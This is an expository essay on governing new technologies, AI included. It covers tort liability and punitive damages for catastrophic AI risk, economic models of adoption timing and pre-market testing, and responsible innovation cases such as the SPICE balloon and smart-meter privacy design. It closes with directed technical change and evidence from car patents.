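In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes that courts make companies pay before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller incident shows that a company was running such a risk.

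Suppose an AI company worth 500 has a one in four chance of causing a minor incident that does 10 of harm, and a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster that does 10,000. The expected harm from the disaster is 100, but the company can pay at most 500, so it expects to pay only 5. A court can make up the other 95 by adding 380 to the ordinary award of 10 whenever a minor incident happens, because a one in four chance of paying 380 adds 95 to the company's expected payments. Those payments then equal the total expected harm.

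The scheme depends on minor incidents being common. If a minor incident had a one in ten chance of happening, the extra award would have to be 950, but the company has only 500. If the disaster came without a warning incident, there would be no case in which to award the damages. Weil accepts this and says liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones.

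A company might also find a cheap way to prevent minor incidents without reducing the risk of disaster. It would then avoid nearly all the damages, and the public would lose the warnings those incidents provide. Weil acknowledges this danger in a reply to critics of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. A court would then have to estimate the chance and scale of a disaster that had never happened, and its connection to the minor incidents. Defenders of late action doubt that officials can make such forecasts, and there is no obvious reason to expect judges and juries to do better.

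Punitive damages also complicate insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that some scholars would limit or bar them so that insurers can price AI liability more easily, while Weil would expand them. The announcement of a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026) describes his attempt to combine the two through strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for the risks that remain uninsurable.

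Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps in the governance of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability deals directly with the central problem, the risk that developers impose on others. His case is strong for harms that a company can pay for, or that come with frequent warnings. But the disasters that most worry supporters of approval may cause more damage than a company can pay for and come without frequent warnings.

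### The precautionary principle and the value of waiting

Supporters of early control often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions reverse Thierer's rule by putting the burden of proof on a technology's makers, and the strictest prohibit its sale until the makers have met that burden.

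The weak version of the precautionary principle is hard to reject because it rules out only the bad argument that uncertainty is by itself a reason to do nothing. It leaves open how much evidence of danger is enough and how much a society should give up for protection. The strong version is more definite, but nobody can prove that a product will never do harm, and doing without a product has risks too. Under the strictest version, a government would have to forbid both releasing a new vaccine and withholding it. Drug approval falls between the weak and strong versions. The maker has to supply the evidence, as under the strong version, but the authority weighs benefits against risks and approves many medicines with serious side effects.

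Economists can specify more exactly when caution is worthwhile. Suppose a product would bring benefits of 10 this year and 10 next year. There is a one in five chance that it is harmful, in which case it will do 80 of damage next year, and nobody can withdraw it after release. Releasing it now is worth 20 minus an expected harm of 16, or 4, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours release.

Now suppose that a year of trials would reveal whether the product is harmful. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit. If the product is safe, as it is in four cases out of five, society still gets the second year's benefit of 10. If it is harmful, society keeps it off the market. The expected value of waiting is therefore 8, twice that of releasing at once. Waiting is worth more even to a society that is indifferent to risk, because it can make the decision with better information.

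Under different assumptions, the same calculation makes waiting a mistake. If the government could withdraw the product after a year, before the damage occurred, immediate release would be worth 18, because society would collect the first year's benefit and still escape the harm. If the chance of harm were below one in seven, immediate release would be better even if it could not be undone. A delay in which nobody learns anything is worth nothing, because the government would then weigh a single year's benefit of 10 against the same expected harm of 16 and refuse to allow release.

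Marchant and Stevens object that a ban stops people from learning. This is therefore a good argument against a moratorium without trials on a product whose effects appear only in use, but a much weaker one against a rule that allows trials.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended this reasoning to a technology that every industry might use. Unlike Gans's model, the one in their 2023 paper, *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, includes the possibility that users cannot go back to the old technology.

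In their model, each sector of the economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If that happens, sectors still using the old technology are safe. The others try to switch back, but some cannot and suffer the damage. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

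Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% initial chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and an even chance that a sector will be stuck. By their formula, the estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds the expected cost of getting trapped:

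*gain this year > (chance that a disaster is coming) × (yearly rate of arrival) × (chance of being stuck) × (lasting loss if stuck)*

At the start, the three probabilities multiply to 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or one in 200 a year. The damage a sector would do ranges from one to five times its output. The least dangerous sectors should switch first and the most dangerous last. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up as people grow confident that no disaster is coming.

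Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that after an initial period a society should usually adopt a technology later if it improves faster. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, as it might if the disaster consisted of people misusing them. If a sector produced 1 a year, did damage of 3, and could not stop using the technology, the net loss would be 2 a year. They discount the future at 4% a year. If the technology improves at 2.6% a year, the loss grows at that rate too, and the present value of all future losses is 2 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 143. If it improves at 3.8%, the present value is 2 ÷ (0.04 − 0.038), or 1,000, about seven times as much.

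Faster growth also reduces the share of a technology's value lost to a few years' delay. When the technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value lies far ahead, so that share is small. By the paper's formula, the sector in this example should switch after about 35 years at the slower growth rate and about 48 at the faster. The whole economy takes about 40 years to adopt the technology in the first case and almost 60 in the second.

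Those figures should not be used as a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman say the model's inputs are hugely uncertain, and the main result depends on assuming that damage grows with capability. In the *Online Appendix* (2024) to the published version, they hold the damage fixed instead. Faster growth then calls for faster adoption, as one would expect, and the whole process is much quicker. They defend their original assumption for AI by arguing that many of the feared dangers come from what more capable models could do. This is plausible for cyberattacks, but less so for harms that depend mainly on how many people use a system.

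Another assumption in the model is that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. If people discover harms mainly by using a technology, slow adoption also slows learning, which weakens the case for delay.

Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the technology too early, because they consider only the part of the damage that would fall on them. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so one of the most dangerous sectors might be among the first to adopt. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each one. A single tax on all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change its order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest barring the most dangerous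 sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and leaving the rest free to use it. They prove that some rule of this kind always improves on no regulation when firms ignore part of the damage. The rule is closer to approval by sector than to a review of each product, and officials need only identify the most dangerous sectors to apply it.

### Combining tests, approval and liability

Neither Shavell's framework nor the model of gradual adoption shows what a regulator should do about a single new product that its maker can test before release. The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles have studied that question twice and reached different answers.

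*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that chooses how novel its algorithm will be. More novel designs are more useful, but their effects on outsiders are less certain. The developer can release the algorithm at once or first test it on a small group to reveal the harm.

They found that approval alone is not enough, because it comes after the developer has chosen the design. Suppose a cautious design is worth 100 to its users and does 10 of harm to others. A bolder design is worth 120 and is equally likely to do no harm or 110 of harm. A regulator who compares benefits with harms will approve either design, whatever the test shows. The cautious design is better for society, with a net value of 90 against an average of 65 for the bolder one. But a developer that can charge users the full value and owes nothing for harm earns 120 from the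 bolder design and only 100 from the cautious one, so it builds the bolder one. Requiring only a test has the same defect if the developer is not liable, and it also lets the developer release a design that tested badly.

Full liability would solve the problem completely in this version of the model, but liability capped at the developer's revenue would not. Suppose an untested algorithm would earn 100 and is equally likely to cause no harm or 300 of harm. On average, releasing it would leave society 50 worse off but the developer 50 better off, because the developer would pay for only 100 of the 300 in harm.

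A compulsory test removes that gamble. If the test shows that the algorithm would do 300 of harm, the developer would keep none of its revenue and so has no reason to sell the algorithm. If the test shows no harm, the developer sells it. Guerreiro and colleagues proved that compulsory testing combined with limited liability gives the best outcome, including the best choice of design, whenever the algorithm is risky enough to be worth testing. The only loss comes from delaying algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately, and this loss is small if the test is short compared with the product's life. The developer does not need anyone's approval, so the result supports testing before release but not pre-market approval as such.

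In the later version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a different conclusion. They take the design as given and assume instead that developers expect less harm than regulators do. This undermines liability even when developers can pay. If an algorithm would earn 100, and the regulator expects 150 of harm while the developer expects 50, the developer will release it, expecting to profit after paying damages.

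A tax based on the regulator's own estimate does better, but it fails at the trial stage. An optimistic developer thinks a trial will probably clear its product, so it wants a larger trial than the regulator does. To correct for this, the tax would have to depend on each developer's optimism, and developers would misreport their beliefs to lower their tax. The regulator can limit the number of people in the trial without knowing those beliefs. Every developer wants at least that many people, so all of them stop at the limit. After the trial, the regulator permits full release or orders the product withdrawn. In this version of the model, a limited trial followed by an approval decision gives the best outcome, even when developers have limited liability.

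In the first of the two versions, liability gives developers a reason to choose a safer design. In the second, approval restrains developers who underestimate the danger. Real developers choose their designs and may also be too optimistic, which suggests using testing, approval and liability together, though neither version proves that this combination is best.

Guerreiro and colleagues' 2026 result also depends on judging outcomes by the regulator's estimate of harm and assuming that no developer is more worried than the regulator. If the regulator overestimates the harm, approval blocks useful products, and measured losses from drug approval show that this can happen. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. Shavell named similar conditions four decades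 earlier.

Approval also depends on what a trial can reveal. In the 2026 model, the chance of learning about the harm rises with the number of people in the trial, with diminishing returns. If a million users would be enough to reveal the harm for certain, then under one possible setting of the formula, a trial of 250,000 people has an even chance of revealing it and a trial of 10,000 has a one in ten chance. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for an extreme case in which only release to the whole population gives a certain answer. A trial can still be useful in that case, but any trial small enough to be safe may miss the harm.

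Some social harms may not appear in small trials. Abiri (2025) argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that rules built around measurable risks suit dangers to security or health but miss the damage that AI systems can do to public trust and shared debate. A trial with a few thousand people might reveal that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but it could not show what happens to a country's politics when most of its citizens get their news from one.

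## The case for building social aims into design

A regulator who sees only a finished product can approve or refuse it, but usually cannot get a different one, as in the earlier of Guerreiro and colleagues' two models. Real firms make hundreds of design choices before they apply for approval, including the materials, the intended users, what the product will record and which of its effects they will measure.

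In a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Winickoff and Pfotenhauer argue that the usual regulatory tools either focus on immediate, easily measured effects or come after the key design decisions. For example, they say, existing rules require devices that connect to the brain to be safe and effective, but may not address their long-term effects on mental privacy. If technical features act on people much as laws do, as Winner held, the public should have some say in them.

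The case for working on design itself is strongest when a product is still too unfinished for anyone to write a rule about it, and the people building it best understand the alternatives. When somebody can write a test, the authority could influence design by requiring it. If firms knew that a brain implant would have to pass a privacy test, they would design for it, just as lighter makers designed for the child-resistance test. That test dealt with a danger that years of fires had already made plain.

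### From parliament to the laboratory

Technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society, began as advice to legislators. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Congressional committees requested studies, and the staff consulted outside experts and interested groups, then wrote reports that set out options without choosing among them. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, but the idea had already spread. The Netherlands set up an equivalent in 1986 to inform its parliament, and OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) describes how similar bodies multiplied through the 1990s and 2000s and how some consulted ordinary citizens as well as experts.

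A report to parliament reaches engineers only if parliament acts on it. Dutch scholars, including Arie Rip and Johan Schot, therefore developed *constructive* technology assessment, which takes the analysis to the people designing the product. Typically, an analyst interviews the developers and writes a few short scenarios of how customers, competitors and regulators might respond to the product. The developers then discuss the scenarios with members of those groups. A firm working on a sensor for food packaging might learn, while it could still build something else, that supermarkets would refuse to pay for the sensor or that shoppers would take it as a sign that the food was old.

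In 2002 the American scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, which runs alongside the research. They wanted a means of "observing, critiquing, and influencing social values as they become embedded in innovations". Erik Fisher turned a similar aim into a method for single laboratories, which he called midstream modulation because it comes between the decision to fund research and the regulation of its products. A social scientist or philosopher joins a research group for about twelve weeks and discusses current decisions with each researcher, covering what prompted them, what the researcher took into account, what the alternatives were and what the outcome might be. The visitor brings no list of rules. The premise is that technical choices already contain social ones, which researchers may notice if they are repeatedly asked to explain their decisions.

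### Twelve weeks in a laboratory

The STIR project (Socio-Technical Integration Research), funded by the US National Science Foundation, coordinated twenty studies of this kind. *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes one of them, which involved eight doctoral students in molecular biology, half at Delft in the Netherlands and half at Arizona State University. Schuurbiers spent eight to twelve hours a week in the laboratory with four of the students. The other four were controls, whom he only interviewed at the start and end of the study.

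Some of the changes were practical. One student found a calculation error while preparing to explain his work to Schuurbiers and his colleagues. Another realised from a chart of his project, drawn with Schuurbiers, that he had taken on too much. Schuurbiers also told one group that its members were opening cupboards with the same gloves they had used to handle a toxic chemical. A heated argument followed, and within days several people had started wearing the lab coats required by the safety rules.

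The wider questions led to more discussion than change. A student at Delft had to choose between putting a human gene and a mouse gene into a microbe. He gave his supervisors only technical reasons for choosing the mouse gene, but after making the choice he told Schuurbiers that he had a moral reservation about the human one. The students also opposed demands that research be socially useful, arguing that nobody can predict which research will be. Yet most of their projects relied on private sponsors who wanted applications, a tension the students came to see when questioned.

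Schuurbiers valued these discussions more for the reflection they prompted than for any visible change in practice. The study is good evidence that an outsider's questions can change habits in a laboratory, but weak evidence about technologies, because it followed four people for three months and the person who recorded the changes was also trying to bring them about.

In *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) describe trying the method at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees. Flipse held weekly meetings for ten weeks with five researchers who were developing a microbe-based process to replace one that used petrochemicals. He also interviewed them before and after the ten weeks. Because a company's researchers also answer to its business side, he asked about the economic aspects of each decision as well as the social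 and technical ones.

At the start of the study, which had no control group, the lead geneticist could not think of any ethical or social issue that had come up in his work over the past year. Three months later he easily named two, genetic modification and the environmental benefits of the process. Four of the five participants had expected the meetings to be an addition to their jobs, but by the end all five considered them part of the job.

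The company's business department had stopped the geneticist from presenting a poster at a conference. He thought that science, and possibly the company, would benefit from openness. After discussing the refusal with Flipse, who also raised it with executives, he got permission to speak at a later conference. By then he had learned to make his case in terms the business department cared about, arguing that the company had to convince the market that its process was greener, but the department still made the decision. Flipse and colleagues list one deliberate change of approach for each researcher, such as organising a symposium or looking for better arguments, but none is a change to the product's features.

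It is still unclear why some researchers accept this kind of help and others don't. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), which draws on 70 ethics workshops, observes that earlier studies document successes more than they analyze the reasons for them. Schuurbiers suggests one reason. His students were reluctant at first but became willing to discuss the purpose of their research after the visits had helped them with their own experiments.

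### Responsible innovation and its four parts

A visitor can work with only a handful of researchers at a time. *Anticipatory governance*, which Guston helped to develop, combines such visits with foresight and public engagement, in universities, in companies and among the public. In a contribution to Winickoff and Pfotenhauer's chapter, he explains that governance includes the choices researchers and users make, and that foresight means considering several plausible futures without predicting which will happen. A team might ask what would follow if a data company bought the records its device collects. If the answer is alarming, the team can store less data, even without knowing how likely the sale is. Guston doesn't think anticipatory governance solves the Collingridge dilemma, but he calls it "the best hope of living within it".

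Research funders took up related ideas under the name *responsible innovation*. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, trace its rise in European Union policy to 2011, when officials asked a workshop in Brussels to help them define the term. The same three scholars published the best-known version of the idea in 2013. It has four parts:

- *Anticipation* means asking what a line of research could lead to, including results that nobody intends.
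- *Reflexivity* means that researchers and funders examine their own aims and assumptions.
- *Inclusion* brings in people from outside the project, especially those it may affect.
- *Responsiveness* means changing the project in the light of what they learn.

Without responsiveness, anticipation, reflection and engagement are only discussion. The version that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) adopted, "anticipate, reflect, engage and act", makes this plainer by using "act" for responsiveness. ORBIT's *Area 4P Framework* turns those four verbs into questions for computing researchers, and defines acting as influencing the direction of the research.

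Inclusion can be a routine part of funding research. Owen and colleagues point to the Alzheimer's Society in Britain, where about 200 carers and people with dementia help set research priorities and sit on the panels that award grants. Britain also held public dialogues about nanotechnology between 2005 and 2008. The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, says that they influenced funding decisions and, in his view, improved some of them. He is not a neutral source, since he was advising EPSRC on nanotechnology at the time.

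AI researchers have tried a version of this later in the process, during peer review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made several acceptances conditional on ethical grounds and rejected one paper outright. Two years later the chairs of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. But the research in a paper under review is already done, so this kind of review is closer to approval than to design.

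### The balloon that stayed on the ground

The best-documented use of responsible innovation to control an experiment was in a British project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Its researchers studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They worked mostly in laboratories and on computers, but they also planned an outdoor test. A helium balloon would hold up a hose, and a pump would push water through it to a height of one kilometre, according to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*.

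The hose would have sprayed only water, so an ordinary safety review would have found little to object to. The dispute was over what the test might lead to. EPSRC, the main funder, therefore set a *stage gate*, a checkpoint that the team had to pass before launching the balloon. An independent panel would judge whether the test was safe and legal, and whether the team had clearly explained the test's purpose, described the technology's possible uses and effects, and found a way to learn what the public thought. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied about safety and legality but asked for more work on the rest. EPSRC postponed the launch planned for that autumn.

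The project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, cancelled the test in 2012. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* attributes his decision to the lack of international agreement on how to govern such research and a possible conflict of interest over a patent. According to Scientific American's *Canceled*, the engineer Hugh Hunt, a SPICE investigator, and an adviser to the workshop that led to SPICE had applied to patent a way of spreading particles from a balloon before the project was proposed. The rest of the team learned of this only a year into the project, although all its members had agreed not to profit from the results. Hunt gave a different reason for the cancellation. He told Physics World that EPSRC still had not cleared the way for the public consultation and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting".

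The stage gate clearly delayed the test for reasons outside the scope of a safety review. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that not passing the stage gate was reason enough to postpone the test. It is harder to judge how much the stage gate contributed to the cancellation, because the patent might have ended the test anyway. The panel's power came from the grant, which Hunt said was the funder's money.

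In a similar project, SCoPEx, Harvard University planned to release small amounts of particles from a balloon. It appointed an advisory committee only after several years of preparation, and one member wrote in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that the late start was a struggle throughout. Environmentalists and Indigenous residents opposed the tests, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without running any, as Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* reports. UC Santa Cruz (2024), where the committee's co-chair teaches, suggested that the rules the committee wrote might be the project's most lasting result.

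This line of research continued despite both cases. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since agreed to fund five outdoor experiments on cooling the climate, including one that would thicken Arctic sea ice with seawater.

### From privacy to a specification: the smart meter

SPICE's stage gate could stop an experiment, but it gave engineers no guidance on what to build instead. *Value sensitive design*, which Batya Friedman and other American computing researchers developed in the 1990s, is meant to provide that guidance. Designers ask whom a product affects and which values are at stake, study what those people want and do, and examine how particular features support or hinder those values. They repeat these tasks as the design changes. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel later described how to turn a value into a specification by first stating a *norm*, which is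 what respecting the value requires in a particular case.

A smart electricity meter that records a household's consumption every 15 minutes and sends the readings to a company produces 96 readings a day, or about 35,000 a year. These readings can show when people get up, go to work and leave for a holiday.

The designers first list the people affected. The householder, the electricity supplier and the company that runs the grid all use the meter or its data. Lodgers, children and guests never signed a contract, but their habits show up in the readings too. The designers then list the values at stake, such as privacy, accurate bills, a reliable grid and lower energy use, and ask what each means here. For privacy, interviews might show that people mind most about outsiders working out their daily routine. The designers also ask what each company needs the data for. The supplier needs to know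 how much to charge. The grid company needs to know how much power a neighbourhood is drawing, but not which house is drawing it.

From this the designers derive a norm, that nobody outside the home should receive more detail than their task requires. They can turn it into three specifications:

1. The meter keeps the quarter-hourly readings and shows them on a display in the home, where they can help the household save energy.
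2. The meter calculates the bill itself, using the supplier's prices, and sends only the total every two months.
3. For the grid company, each meter adds a secret number to its reading before sending it. The meters in a neighbourhood agree on numbers that add up to zero.

Under the third specification, each home adds a secret number to its usage, and the secret numbers sum to zero. Suppose three homes use 2, 5 and 3 units in a quarter of an hour, and their secret numbers are 40, −15 and −25. The grid company receives 42, −10 and −22. It cannot tell from any one of these figures what a household used, but they add up to 10, the true total.

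Then the designers test the result against the other values. If the third home's meter fails, the company receives only 42 and −10, which add up to 32, although the remaining homes used 7. The designers must add a way to recover from such faults, which costs money and may weaken the privacy protection. Electricity theft also becomes harder to trace to a particular house. So they return to the list of values and decide how to trade privacy against reliability.

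Value sensitive design doesn't dictate which norm designers choose. Another team could decide that privacy means control, and let households sell their detailed readings. The method does require designers to state their choice openly and connect it to a feature that others can inspect.

The Dutch government proposed to make smart meters compulsory before it had dealt with their effects on privacy, and in 2009 the upper house of parliament refused to pass the law for that reason. The revised law let people decline the meter or have its remote readings switched off. Parliament could still demand this because most homes did not yet have a meter. The case supports acting early, though the action came from legislators with a veto and owed little to any design method.

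### Standards and data protection by design

The masking scheme works only if every meter in the neighbourhood uses it, so competing manufacturers would need a common technical standard. Standards are a powerful way to build values into products. When a committee specifies how products fit together, its choices shape every product built to the standard, and a firm that dislikes those choices can't easily depart from them alone.

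Internet addresses are an example. Under an early version of the current addressing standard, IPv6, a device could build half of its address from a permanent number in its network hardware. Anyone who saw that number at home and again at a hotel could tell it was the same device. In 2001, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes these standards, published an extension that let devices use random, temporary numbers instead. This made a more private design available to everyone, but operating system makers still had to decide whether to turn it on.

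Other standards cover how a company works rather than the product itself. *PAS 440* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, is a guide to responsible innovation for companies. Its steering group included universities and the OECD, as well as the supermarket chain Sainsbury's and the pesticide and seed company Syngenta. A plan for a European standards workshop, CEN (2021), grew out of trials in which eight companies drew up roadmaps for responsible innovation, partly by introducing "design for values" into product development. There is good reason to include firms, because they know what is practicable, but a company can follow this kind of guide faithfully and still sell the product it would have sold anyway. The OECD classes standards and codes of practice as soft law, which guides conduct without the force of legislation.

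Data protection by design has been a legal requirement in the EU since 2018. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to build safeguards into how they handle personal data, both when they plan a system and when they run it. By default, they may process only the data needed for each specific purpose. A supplier that needs six meter readings a year to send bills should therefore not collect 35,000 unless it has another lawful purpose that requires them. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaches Article 25 up to €10 million, or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

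The article lets an organisation take account of a safeguard's cost and the state of the technology, so the organisation can argue that masked readings are too expensive or too new. The duty falls only on whoever decides why and how to use the data, which excludes a manufacturer that only sells meters. The regulation's preamble merely encourages such firms to think about data protection. The law affects them indirectly, if their customers ask for compliant meters. How much it has changed products needs to be measured.

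### Power over firms

Critics say these methods work only on people who agree to take part. Schuurbiers concedes much of this. The visitor is a guest in the laboratory who must avoid offending the hosts and has no authority over them in a serious disagreement about values. Flipse and colleagues note that most research and development in Europe and the United States takes place in companies. A company can end the visit at any time.

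Jones gives the example of Wonga, a British lender that used existing technology to check applicants automatically and grant short-term loans online at any hour. It later agreed with the regulator to write off £220 million of loans to people who could not afford them. No research funder could have prevented this, because publicly funded research had helped produce the underlying hardware and software years earlier, and a private firm alone decided to use them this way. The regulator intervened afterwards.

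In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (2011) praises Schuurbiers's study but also argues that thoughtful laboratory scientists may not be enough to redirect a technology unless funders and other powerful institutions change too. His example is genetically modified crops in Britain, where protesters campaigned for years and destroyed field trials. In 2004 a review panel for the main public funder of crop science acknowledged the public's concerns and recommended giving more priority to research on other kinds of crops, which a new funding programme began to do in 2007. Although nobody had invited the protesters to take part, they helped change what laboratories worked on, which is more than either of the embedded studies achieved. However, they did this by influencing how public money was spent, and seed companies had their own money.

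Supporters have two main replies. One is to give the outsiders a formal position. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) proposes that social scientists lead parts of research projects, or share leadership of the whole, instead of only advising. The other is to build social aims into the way companies already make decisions. Flipse and colleagues suggest tying these aims to the performance indicators a firm uses to judge its projects. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), which examines the work of AI ethics staff, mainly at social media and business software companies, looks for the results of that work in product development. Indicators would get a manager's attention, but a company will probably choose ones that fit its commercial plans, as greener production did at DSM. Where a social aim would cost the firm money, someone outside the firm needs the power to insist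 on it, as EPSRC had through its grant and a data protection authority has through fines.

Followers of Hayek object that such power would be misplaced, because only the market can gather what millions of people know and want. Jones considers this the strongest criticism of responsible innovation and accepts part of it. He answers that markets weight people's wishes by their money, so they neglect tropical diseases and cater to rich people who want to visit space. That is a good reason to doubt that the market's choices are always socially desirable, but it doesn't show that a workshop would choose better. Jones admits that people often can't say what they want from a technology until they have seen it.

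### Consultation after the decision

A more uncomfortable criticism is that these methods can make decisions look democratic when officials or companies have already made them. Owen and colleagues themselves asked, with some reason, whether responsible innovation might merely "smooth the pathway for pre-defined policy goals". The official who opened the 2011 Brussels workshop said that civil society had to take part early "to avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards". In 2012 another official spoke on a panel about whether responsible innovation could speed up Europe's economic renewal. Jones recalls that many enthusiasts for nanotechnology supported public dialogue because they feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

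Owen and colleagues answer that responsible innovation should improve decisions and give the public a say in the purposes of research, including why it should be done and who will benefit. They also observe that the officials' motives were mixed. A funder that starts a dialogue out of fear may still learn from it and change its plans, as Jones believes happened with nanotechnology.

Whether a consultation has authority over a project is easier to check than the organisers' motives for holding it. Before it begins, the organisers can say which findings would change the project and who would have to act on them. EPSRC did this for SPICE, and the balloon could not fly until the team met the panel's conditions. A company that adopts a voluntary guide makes no such commitment unless it names somebody who can delay the product.

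## Steering research with money, prices and timing

EPSRC could keep the SPICE balloon on the ground because it was funding the project. Governments can also influence technology without funding the research, by changing prices. A petrol tax gives every car maker a reason to work on batteries, even if the tax law doesn't mention batteries. This kind of policy changes which inventions are profitable and leaves the designs to engineers.

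The underlying economic theory, *directed technical change*, is that prices, subsidies and market size influence which technologies get invented. If this is right, every society already steers research through its taxes and purchases, whether or not it means to.

### Why research follows the established technology

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that can run on "clean" or "dirty" machines, such as solar plants and coal plants. In each round, scientists choose which kind to improve and go where they expect the larger profit:

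*profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = price effect × market size effect × past progress*

Past progress draws research towards the more advanced technology, because a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one. If customers can easily switch, market size does too, since more people work with the better machines and would buy a new model. Only the price effect draws research towards the less advanced technology, whose output is scarcer and sells for more. When clean and dirty energy are good substitutes, the price effect has little effect on where research goes. Research then goes to the established technology and its lead grows, even if nobody prefers pollution.

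Suppose dirty machines have a quality of 100 and clean ones a quality of 50, and whichever kind scientists work on improves by 10% a round. Under one setting of the model's formula, the profit from research rises roughly with the square of quality, so clean research earns about a quarter as much as dirty research. To attract every scientist, a subsidy has to raise the profit from clean research to 4.4 times its market level. After eight rounds, clean machines reach a quality of 107, and the government can end the subsidy because clean research is now more profitable.

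If the government waits four rounds before starting, dirty machines reach 146 while clean ones stay at 50. The subsidy must then begin at 9.4 times the market profit and last twelve rounds. The calculation estimates the cost of one form of entrenchment. The economy also grows more slowly while the clean technology catches up, so starting late prolongs the slowdown.

The optimistic result depends on how easily clean energy can replace dirty energy. If the two are very close substitutes and the environment is healthy enough at the start, a temporary subsidy prevents disaster. If they are weaker substitutes, the subsidy still redirects research, but progress in clean technology makes the economy richer and so raises demand for dirty energy too. Pollution keeps growing, and only permanent regulation can stop it. If the economy needs both kinds of energy together, research subsidies cannot prevent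 disaster, and economic growth has to stop to avoid it. Acemoglu and colleagues think close substitution is realistic for renewable energy, provided it can be stored and transported efficiently.

Even in the optimistic case, the best policy in the model combines a research subsidy with a carbon tax. The tax reduces pollution now, and the subsidy changes what scientists work on. Achieving both with a tax alone would require a rate so high that it did unnecessary economic damage.

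### Fuel prices and car patents

The main test of the theory comes from the car industry. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. They counted only inventions with patent filings in the United States, Europe and Japan, to exclude trivial ones.

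The researchers calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, because oil shocks and recessions affect all firms at once and a simple comparison of fuel prices and patents over time would prove little. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, the American price would count twice as much as the German one, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. When Germany raised its fuel tax, firms that relied on the German market should have responded more than others. The weights came from patents filed before 1986, so later research could not affect them.

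| A 10% rise in | Change in a firm's clean patents | Change in its dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| The fuel price it faces | +10% | −6% |
| Its own stock of clean patents | +3% | About 0 |
| Its own stock of dirty patents | +1% | +6% |
| Other firms' clean patents where its inventors work | +3% | −1% |
| Other firms' dirty patents where its inventors work | −2% | +2% |

Firms responded to prices, but they also tended to stick with technologies that they and their neighbours already knew. A firm with many engine patents also produced slightly more clean patents, so some of its skills carried over. The basic 2012 model assumes instead that progress on one technology does not advance the other.

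The effect on clean patents is less certain than the table suggests. Other statistical methods gave similar results for the full period. For the years from 1991 alone, Aghion and colleagues' preferred method still showed about 8% more clean patents for a 10% price rise, but two alternatives showed no clear effect. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports ample evidence from other work that innovation responds to energy prices, though Dechezleprêtre and Hémous also co-wrote the car study.

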